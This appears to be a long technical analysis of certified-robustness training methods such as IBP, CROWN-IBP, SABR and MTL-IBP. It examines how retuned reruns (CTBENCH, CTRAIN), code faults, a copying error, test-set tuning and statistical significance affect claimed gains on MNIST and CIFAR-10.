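If retraining produces looser bounds, the share of images classified correctly but not certified can grow by more than certified accuracy falls, which raises clean accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, ending training with κ at 1/2 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy from 60.78% to 66.23% but lowered certified accuracy from 44.81% to 41.52%. The share of images that were correct but not certified grew from 15.97% to 24.71%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, however, the same change improved both clean and certified accuracy.

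The direction of the change also depends on what the researcher tunes for. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus, while De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP, tuned for the sum of the two. These goals can lead to different networks. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the earlier published result was 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, and Mao and colleagues got 67.60% and 57.11%. Their certified accuracy is 3.14 points higher, but the sum is 0.78 points lower.

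That loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. Kaulen and colleagues later found settings for CROWN-IBP that gave 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, so neither of the earlier networks was close to the best trade-off.

### CTBENCH's retuned networks

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because researchers often copied competitors' results from earlier papers, even when those papers had used different verifiers and time limits. They put six certified training methods into one codebase, tuned each one, and evaluated all the networks with the same sequence of verifiers. These are their MNIST results beside the earlier published ones:

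| Radius and method | Clean, published | Clean, CTBENCH | Certified, published | Certified, CTBENCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, IBP | 98.84% | 98.87% | 97.95% | 98.26% |
| 0.1, CROWN-IBP | 98.83% | 98.94% | 97.76% | 98.21% |
| 0.1, SABR | 99.23% | 99.08% | 98.22% | 98.40% |
| 0.1, TAPS | 99.19% | 99.16% | 98.39% | 98.52% |
| 0.1, STAPS | 99.15% | 99.11% | 98.37% | 98.47% |
| 0.1, MTL-IBP | 99.25% | 99.18% | 98.38% | 98.37% |
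| 0.3, IBP | 97.67% | 98.54% | 93.10% | 93.80% |
| 0.3, CROWN-IBP | 98.18% | 98.48% | 92.98% | 93.90% |
| 0.3, SABR | 98.75% | 98.66% | 93.40% | 93.68% |
| 0.3, TAPS | 97.94% | 98.56% | 93.62% | 93.95% |
| 0.3, STAPS | 98.53% | 98.74% | 93.51% | 93.64% |
| 0.3, MTL-IBP | 98.80% | 98.74% | 93.62% | 93.90% |

Certified accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while clean accuracy fell in six. IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two oldest methods, gained the most at both radii. At ε = 0.3, the best method certified 52 more images than IBP in the published results and 15 more in CTBENCH.

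This weakens some claims about methods without casting doubt on any earlier certificate. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, reports that the method improves on all existing ones in both clean and certified accuracy. In CTBENCH at ε = 0.3, SABR still has higher clean accuracy than IBP, but IBP certifies 12 more images. The original SABR network may be as robust as reported. The comparison changed mainly because IBP could be trained to do better than its published figure.

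CTBENCH is an improved rerun rather than an exact replication. Mao and colleagues changed the training settings, corrected parts of the code and often used a different verifier. They also trained with one fixed seed, whereas they say the published figures are the best of three. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a faithful rerun with one seed would usually score a little lower.

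CTBENCH separated some of these changes for one network. Training IBP at ε = 0.3 with the published settings gave a certified accuracy of 93.18%, eight images more than the published 93.10%. Tuning then raised it to 93.80%, so most of the gain came from better settings. One possible reason is the training radius, since Zhang and colleagues trained at ε = 0.4 for tests at 0.3, while CTBENCH uses 0.3 for both. If the published IBP network also used a larger training radius, the reduction would help explain why its clean accuracy rose by 0.87 points.

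Tuning can also pick out lucky runs. When Mao and colleagues varied only the strength of a penalty on large weights, the IBP network's certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 went from 93.56% with no penalty to 93.82%, 93.66% and 93.76% as the penalty increased. (Their main results give 93.80% for the weakest penalty, two images fewer.) A gradual change in the penalty is unlikely to cause such an uneven pattern by itself, so some of the differences probably arise because any change in settings alters the course of training.

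On CIFAR-10, part of the apparent improvement comes from the verifier. The published certified accuracy for IBP at 2/255 is 52.85%, and CTBENCH reports 55.99%. The published figure seems to come from an incomplete verifier, since Kaulen and colleagues compare it with their own results from incomplete verification. With interval bounds alone, the CTBENCH network reaches 54.22%. If the published figure was also computed with interval bounds, the new network accounts for 1.37 points of the gain and the stronger verifier for the other 1.77.

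These networks take much longer to verify than to train. On one graphics card, Mao and colleagues trained the IBP network for ε = 0.3 in about 43 minutes, but certifying the test set took almost nine hours. Someone with limited computing time could train several networks and evaluate them with a fast incomplete verifier, as long as the published result includes an accuracy from the same kind of verifier.

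### Faults in batch normalisation

Mao and colleagues found two faults in earlier code for batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's input $z$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a batch:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

One fault arises when a program combines gradient accumulation with batch normalisation. Gradient accumulation handles a batch too large for the graphics card's memory by splitting it into sub-batches, adding up their gradients and updating the weights once. Without batch normalisation, this gives the same update as processing the whole batch together, apart from rounding. With batch normalisation, the network normalises each sub-batch using that sub-batch's own mean and standard deviation. Splitting 128 images into four groups of 32 makes the mean twice as noisy, because its typical error falls with the square root of the number of images.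 A large batch then has little advantage over a small one. Mao and colleagues' code avoids this by first running the whole batch through the network to compute the statistics, then using them for every sub-batch.

The other fault is that the statistics change within a single training step. Earlier programs often ran the PGD attack with averages accumulated over past batches, but computed the clean loss with statistics from the current batch. Suppose a neuron's input is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the accumulated mean is 1.0 and the current batch's mean is 1.4, the rescaled value is 0.2 during the attack and −0.2 in the clean loss. The ReLU that follows is then on during the attack and off in the clean loss, so the two losses are computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues say this prevented researchers from training on a mixture of the two losses. Their code sets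 the statistics once per batch, from the unmodified images, and uses them throughout the step.

It isn't clear how much these faults affected published results. The IBP experiment that gave 93.18% with the published settings hardly tests the second correction, because IBP training uses no attack and this recipe gave the clean loss no weight. Mao and colleagues report that mixing in the clean loss can help a lot at small radii. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, they used a mixture for SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, but these methods gained at most 0.18 points over the published results, less than IBP and CROWN-IBP gained without a mixture.

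Some researchers compute these statistics only from unmodified images, while De Palma and colleagues use adversarial examples when computing the interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the choice makes a decisive difference. They followed De Palma and colleagues for SABR and MTL-IBP, and an older convention based on unmodified images for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Both groups' descriptions show why a written recipe may not be enough. Papers seldom specify which images are used to compute the statistics at each step, so someone retraining the network has to read the original code.

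### The smaller CNN5 network

Mao and colleagues also compared their codebase with De Palma and colleagues' on CNN5, a smaller network with five layers. They used settings tuned for CNN7 in both cases, to reduce the advantage of tuning:

| Method | Clean, De Palma's code | Clean, CTBENCH | Certified, De Palma's code | Certified, CTBENCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 93.16% | 98.19% | 81.81% | 92.88% |
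| SABR | 97.33% | 98.41% | 90.87% | 92.62% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.39% | 98.41% | 91.45% | 92.49% |

The ranking of MTL-IBP and IBP depends on the code and settings. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 9.64 percentage points higher than IBP's with De Palma and colleagues' code, but 0.39 points lower with CTBENCH.

The 11-point difference for IBP is probably not typical of the gap between the two codebases. If these are MNIST networks, as their accuracies suggest, a clean accuracy of 93.16% is very low, so the IBP run may have partly failed. The gap for MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues' own method, is only about one point. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the code, because Mao and colleagues label the two alternatives as different "code and hyperparameters".

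Mao and colleagues don't name the dataset or radius for this comparison. Elsewhere, they report that their CNN5 network trained with IBP on MNIST failed to certify 771 images at ε = 0.3, which gives a certified accuracy of 92.29%. That is 59 images below 92.88%. If both figures refer to MNIST at this radius, CTBENCH produced two different results for the same method and architecture, and they don't explain why.

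### Retraining with published CIFAR-10 settings

Kaulen and colleagues came closer to an exact replication. To check that the gains from their tuning didn't simply come from a different codebase, they retrained four methods in CTRAIN with the published settings. They evaluated the networks with CROWN, an incomplete verifier, and concluded that the differences from the published results were "negligible".

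For two of the four methods, SABR and CROWN-IBP, comparing published and retrained accuracies isn't a fair test of replication. SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 62.84% as published and 46.29% after retraining, but the published figure comes from a complete verifier. The lower figure is about what a successful rerun should give without one, since Mao and colleagues' SABR network scored 44.79% when verified with CROWN-IBP and 63.61% with branch and bound. The published results for CROWN-IBP training come from a different architecture and a longer training schedule. At 2/255, the published and retrained certified accuracies are both 53.97%, but clean accuracy differs by more than four points, so the match is not evidence of a successful replication.

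The other two methods have published results from incomplete verification:

| Method and radius | Clean, published | Clean, retrained | Certified, published | Certified, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.11% | 80.04% | 51.35% | 50.09% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.35% | 54.34% | 34.64% | 32.33% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 66.84% | 67.35% | 52.85% | 53.21% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.94% | 48.04% | 34.97% | 33.63% |

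The published figures in the IBP rows may come from interval bounds instead of CROWN. On a network trained with IBP, CROWN can certify fewer images than interval bounds can, so this difference alone could lower the result at 8/255.

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell by 2.31 points, or 231 images, which is too much to call "negligible". The drop is almost five times MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP at this radius, which is 0.47 points. Kaulen and colleagues themselves treat differences above 0.5 points as significant elsewhere in the paper. By that standard, three of the four certified accuracies in the table changed significantly.

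Some of the fall at 8/255 may reflect a trade-off with clean accuracy, which rose by almost a point. The new network may also be harder to verify without being much less robust. It still classified 38.06% of the images correctly under attack, so a complete verifier could certify up to 5.73 points more than CROWN did. Batch size is another possible cause. Kaulen and colleagues say they used 512 images per batch in all their experiments, four times the usual number for CIFAR-10. If that includes this one, they didn't reproduce the published recipe exactly.

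The larger differences don't undermine Kaulen and colleagues' main conclusion, because the gains they found after tuning are unlikely to come from the CTRAIN codebase. If CTRAIN had an unfair advantage, the published settings should have given better results in it than in the original code, but certified accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons.

### A copying error in the SABR results

A retrained network can also seem better or worse because someone miscopied the published figure. Mao and colleagues list SABR's published certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 as 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues list it as 92.98%. Both list its clean accuracy as 98.75%.

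The original paper, *Certified Training*, reports 98.75% clean and 93.40% certified accuracy, so the error is in Kaulen and colleagues' table. They probably copied the wrong row, because 92.98% is also the published figure for CROWN-IBP in the same table, matching the 7.02% verified error that Zhang and colleagues reported for that method.

The mistake makes Kaulen and colleagues' own SABR network look like a larger improvement than it is. Its certified accuracy of 93.43% is 0.45 points above the miscopied figure but only 0.03 points, or three images, above the correct one.

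## How large a difference must be to change a conclusion

A small difference in accuracy isn't enough to conclude that one training method is better than another, although a single counterexample is enough to refute a certificate. In CTBENCH's list of earlier results for MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified accuracies of six methods range from 92.98% to 93.62%, a difference of 64 images out of 10,000. Differences this small can come from the choice of test images, chance in training, or how researchers chose the settings.

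### Error from the test sample

Sampling error matters when someone uses a certified accuracy to estimate the result on other digits from the same source. For an accuracy of 93%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives:

| Test images | Standard error, points | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.6 | 87.9% to 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 91.4% to 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 92.5% to 93.5% |

The formula assumes that the images are independent random draws, which isn't quite true of MNIST. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the digits to the people who wrote them. The first 5,001 test images come from high school students, and the other 4,999, which are much cleaner, come from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. Digits by the same person tend to look alike, so the true sampling error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives.

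The order of the images also matters to anyone who verifies only the first 100 or 1,000 to save time. All of those digits come from the students, so certified accuracy will probably be lower than on the full test set. A random sample avoids this problem.

### Comparing 93.10% with 93.62%

The published certified accuracies at ε = 0.3 are 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for MTL-IBP, a difference of 52 images. If each network had its own random sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be

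$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9310 \times 0.0690}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.9362 \times 0.0638}{10{,}000}} = 0.0035,$$

or 0.35 percentage points. The difference of 0.52 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good networks would produce a lead this large for MTL-IBP about 7% of the time, which is weak evidence.

But both networks were tested on the same images. An image that both certify, or that neither certifies, has no effect on the difference between them. Only the images on which they disagree matter. Let $n_{12}$ be the number that only the second network certifies, and $n_{21}$ the number that only the first certifies. Yadav and Bottou give this condition for concluding that the first network is worse:

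$$n_{12} - n_{21} \;\ge\; z\,\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}},$$

where $z$ is about 1.7 for 95% confidence. They wrote it for ordinary classification errors, but it works equally well for missing certificates. If the networks are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin flip, and the difference between heads and tails in $n$ flips has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$.

Nobody has published the number of images on which these two networks disagree. If it is 200, MTL-IBP must have succeeded on 126 of them and IBP on 74, because the difference is 52. The standard error of that difference is √200, or about 14 images, so the lead is about 3.7 standard errors. Two equally good networks would produce a lead this large less than once in 5,000 times.

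### How often certified networks disagree

Pairing helps because certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks succeeded on each test image at ε = 0.3, and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently:

| Networks that certify the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
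| Images observed | 452 | 73 | 53 | 51 | 80 | 111 | 9,180 |
| Images expected if independent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 | 445 | 2,698 | 6,816 |

These counts also give the average number of disagreements between two networks. Six networks form 15 pairs, and if $k$ of them certify an image, $k(6-k)$ pairs disagree on it. Summing this over all images and dividing by 15 gives an average of 163 per pair, so the assumed figure of 200 is realistic. Even if IBP and MTL-IBP disagreed on 900 images, a lead of 52 would still meet the 95% condition.

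The same calculation for other settings shows how much pairing lowers the lead needed for 95% confidence. All figures are images out of 10,000.

| Dataset and radius | Average disagreements | Disagreements if independent | Lead needed, paired | Lead needed, independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 73 | 320 | 14 | 29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 163 | 1,160 | 21 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,510 | 4,760 | 64 | 113 |
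| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,120 | 4,540 | 55 | 111 |

Networks with different architectures also share many failures. At ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues' five-layer IBP network failed to certify 771 MNIST images, and their seven-layer network failed on 620. The two networks had 526 of these failures in common, whereas independent failures would have overlapped on about 48 images. Some digits seem to be hard for any network trained this way.

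A lead of 21 images is enough only if someone planned a single comparison in advance. With 15 pairs, one could easily reach that lead by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the required lead to about 35 images. The largest lead among the six networks is 31, for TAPS over STAPS, so no pair reaches the required lead if the results of those two differ about as often as the average pair's.

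A paired test also requires the same verifier and time limit for both networks, since a weaker verifier alone could make one network score lower than the other.

### Why a paired test can't settle which method is better

A paired test shows whether two particular sets of weights would probably perform differently on new digits, but not what would happen if someone trained both networks again. Mao and colleagues trained each MNIST network with three seeds, which gives a rough measure of how much results vary between training runs. The last column divides the gain over the published certified accuracy by the standard deviation of the three runs.

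| Radius and method | Published | Average of three runs | Standard deviation | Gain in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, IBP | 97.95% | 98.25% | 0.03 | 10.0 |
| 0.1, CROWN-IBP | 97.76% | 98.17% | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 0.1, SABR | 98.22% | 98.42% | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| 0.1, TAPS | 98.39% | 98.50% | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| 0.1, STAPS | 98.37% | 98.38% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1, MTL-IBP | 98.38% | 98.31% | 0.06 | −1.2 |
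| 0.3, IBP | 93.10% | 93.82% | 0.10 | 7.2 |
| 0.3, CROWN-IBP | 92.98% | 93.84% | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| 0.3, SABR | 93.40% | 93.64% | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| 0.3, TAPS | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.3, STAPS | 93.51% | 93.60% | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0.3, MTL-IBP | 93.62% | 93.82% | 0.21 | 1.0 |

The MTL-IBP runs at ε = 0.3 show how a paired test can mislead. Three results with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points must have a range between 0.36 and 0.42 points, so the best and worst networks differ by roughly 36 to 42 images. If these two disagree on 163 images, a paired test puts the difference at 2.8 standard errors or more. The difference may well be real, but both networks were trained with the same recipe, so it is not evidence that one method is better than another.

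A difference between methods has to be judged against the variation between runs. Pooling the six standard deviations at ε = 0.3 gives about 0.12 points. To be significant at the 95% level, a difference must therefore be about 0.37 points with one run per method, or about 0.21 points between the averages with three runs per method.

IBP and MTL-IBP both average 93.82%, so these runs give no evidence that either is better at certification. TAPS has the highest average, but it leads IBP by only 0.08 points. The largest difference, between TAPS and STAPS, is 0.30 points, which is slightly below the threshold of about 0.33 appropriate for the largest of 15 differences.

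### Do CTBENCH's gains exceed three standard deviations?

Mao and colleagues say their improvements over published results are significant, and that most exceed three standard deviations. At ε = 0.3, the gains for IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR are that large, but those for TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP are not. SABR's gain of 0.24 points exceeds three standard deviations because its three runs gave very similar results, while MTL-IBP's gain of 0.20 points is smaller than one standard deviation.

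Across all the datasets and radii tested, average certified accuracy rose in 23 of 30 comparisons, and in 15 of those it rose by more than three standard deviations. "Most" is therefore accurate if it refers only to the comparisons that improved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only IBP and STAPS improved, neither by more than three standard deviations.

Three standard deviations is also weaker evidence when the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs. If the true standard deviation is known, a normally distributed result lands at least that far from the mean about once in 370 times. With an estimate from three runs, a fourth run of the same recipe would land at least three estimated standard deviations from the average of the first three about 12% of the time. SABR's standard deviation of 0.06 could easily be an underestimate, since the pooled figure is twice as large. But each published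 figure was the best of three runs, so the table probably understates the improvement in a typical run.

The gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP are large enough to remain convincing despite these doubts, and they weaken the case for newer methods. Mao and colleagues compare the methods by verified error. In the published results, IBP's error is 6.90% and the best competitor's is 6.38%, so IBP's is 8.15% higher in relative terms. In CTBENCH's main results, the errors are 6.20% for IBP and 6.05% for the best competitor, a relative difference of 2.48%. With the three-run averages, the difference is about 1.3%.

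With better tuning, IBP gained 72 images on average, more than MTL-IBP's published lead of 52. This changed the comparison more than sampling or chance in training would be expected to. No significance test on the published networks could have revealed the effect of better tuning, because such a test treats the networks' weights as fixed.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers usually try many settings and publish the best result. If they choose it by its accuracy on the test images, that accuracy will tend to be too high, because some settings do well by luck. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and their results vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The best result will be about 0.30 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the average. A new run with the winning settings would, on average, lose all of that advantage.

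In practice, some settings are better than others, so luck accounts for less of the winner's result. But the number of attempts is realistic. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method in each benchmark, and they say the search for CTBENCH needed up to 250 evaluations. A method that gets more attempts than its competitors has more chances to be lucky, so giving every method the same number makes the comparison fairer, even if every result is somewhat inflated.

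The standard way to avoid this inflation is to choose settings on a validation set, images kept out of both training and testing, and then use the test set once. Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as common in certified training and "clearly problematic". They still tuned on the test set in their main experiments to make their results comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a validation set drawn at random from the training images.

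Networks chosen on the test set gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than those chosen on the validation set, for all four methods at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

The experiment supports the direction of this effect more strongly than its size. The validation set took 20% of the training images (10,000 on CIFAR-10). Unless Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen networks on all 50,000, those networks had less training data, which would lower their accuracy even without a selection effect. The experiment also doesn't cover MNIST, where accuracies vary less between runs.

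### What fresh MNIST digits show

Researchers have used the same 10,000 MNIST test images for decades, so the field may have tuned its methods to them. The creators of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. To check for this tuning, Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original collection of handwriting and tested several networks on them.

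The table gives error rates on unmodified images for networks trained on the original MNIST training set. The four lettered models come from an online MNIST challenge.

| Network | Official 10,000 images | New 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge model a | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Challenge model c | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| Challenge model d | 0.58% | 0.69% |
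| LeNet5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Challenge model b | 0.86% | 0.97% |

Every network did slightly worse on the new images, but only two of the 21 pairs switched order: VGG-11 with ResNet-18, and LeNet5 with challenge model b. The networks in each of these pairs had differed by just 0.04 points, or four images, on the official test set.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, which means comparing classifiers on the same images. In one example, two classifiers have error rates of 2.0% and 1.7% and disagree on 50 images, of which the second classifies 40 correctly. The conclusion that the second is better would hold even if this were one of 4,545 comparisons made on the same test set. A single classifier's error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments, the 95% range for the 2.0% error rate is already 1.5% to 2.5%.

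These results suggest that overusing a test set inflates accuracies more than it changes rankings. However, they cover only clean accuracy, and nobody has published a similar check for certified accuracy. Certifying existing networks on a random sample of the 50,000 reconstructed digits would be one way to do it.

### Comparing methods by their Pareto fronts

A comparison of certified accuracy alone ignores clean accuracy, which researchers can often lower to raise certified accuracy. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Among the settings tried, neither accuracy can rise on this front without the other falling.

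Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing the whole front of each method instead of a single network. For each method, an optimiser proposes 100 settings, using earlier results to guide later choices, and the search runs three times with different seeds. Complete verification of every network would take too long, so they measure certified accuracy during the search with fast incomplete verifiers. They then run αβ-CROWN on only a selection of the best networks.

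For MNIST at ε = 0.3, they list these networks:

| Method | Clean | Certified | Dominated by another in the table? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SABR | 98.77% | 93.43% | No |
| SABR | 98.75% | 93.55% | No |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66% | 93.73% | No |
| IBP | 98.55% | 93.89% | No |
| IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.98% | 93.22% | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94% | 93.25% | Yes |

In the published results, the MTL-IBP network dominated the IBP network. Here neither dominates the other, because MTL-IBP classifies 11 more unmodified images correctly than the first IBP network in the table but certifies 16 fewer. Someone who cares most about clean accuracy might choose SABR, and someone who needs as many certificates as possible might choose IBP.

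Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP perform very similarly and all contribute to the combined front. They advise readers to interpret reported gains on this benchmark cautiously because well-tuned basic methods already do well, and they ask researchers to highlight only significant improvements.

A front shows the best settings the search found, which may not be the best possible for the method. Mao and colleagues trained a CROWN-IBP network with 98.48% clean and 93.90% certified accuracy, which dominates both CROWN-IBP networks in the table. CROWN-IBP's poor results here are therefore due at least as much to the search or the training setup as to the method. The fast verifiers can also cause the search to miss good settings. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the CIFAR-10 front at 2/255, certified accuracies from fast and complete verification had a rank correlation of only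 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Chance in training affects Pareto fronts too. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during the search, so luck could put a mediocre setting on the front or keep a good one off it. When they retrained the selected settings with three seeds and averaged the results, some dominated others, which can't happen on a true front.

### The half-point threshold

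Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 percentage points. They chose this threshold because it was the largest standard deviation they observed when they trained each method with three seeds.

For MNIST at ε = 0.3, half a point is a fairly strict standard. With a standard deviation of 0.12 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.17, so 0.5 points is about three standard deviations. Mao and colleagues' six certified networks are within 0.31 points of each other, so no two differ significantly by this standard.

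On CIFAR-10, the same threshold can be too low. In CTBENCH, the standard deviation for IBP at 2/255 is 0.68 points, so two single runs would differ by more than half a point about 60% of the time. A threshold based on one standard deviation is also low for the noisiest methods, because the difference between two runs varies more than either run does.

MTL-IBP's published lead of 0.52 points over IBP on MNIST just passes the half-point threshold, yet it disappeared once Mao and colleagues tuned both methods. A threshold that allows for chance doesn't correct for poor tuning of the competing method.

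### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to repeated runs is the computing time they take. Kaulen and colleagues say that training every setting several times during the search would be computationally infeasible. On TinyImageNet, one search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours. Three runs per setting would take about 4,700 hours, or more than six months if done one after another.

Researchers can avoid repeating the whole search by trying each setting once, choosing a few finalists, and retraining only those with new seeds. If they report the average of the new runs and leave out the original one, they also remove most of the luck that helped the finalists get chosen. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the training and certification times that Mao and colleagues report add up to 82 hours for one run of all six methods on a single graphics card, so two more runs of each would take about a week.

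Certification accounts for 70 of those 82 hours, so faster verification would save the most time. Interval bounds are enough to measure how much IBP-trained networks vary between runs. For networks with looser bounds, certifying only a random sample of test images and shortening the time limit can reduce the time needed.

The objection to repeating runs is strongest when the difference is small, because small differences take more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.12 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points would require about 23 runs of each method, while a difference of 0.2 points would require about seven. Training and certifying 23 IBP networks would take about nine days at the speed of CTBENCH's experiments. Researchers who can't do enough runs can still publish the network and its certificates, but they have no basis for claiming that a lead of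 ten images comes from a better training method.
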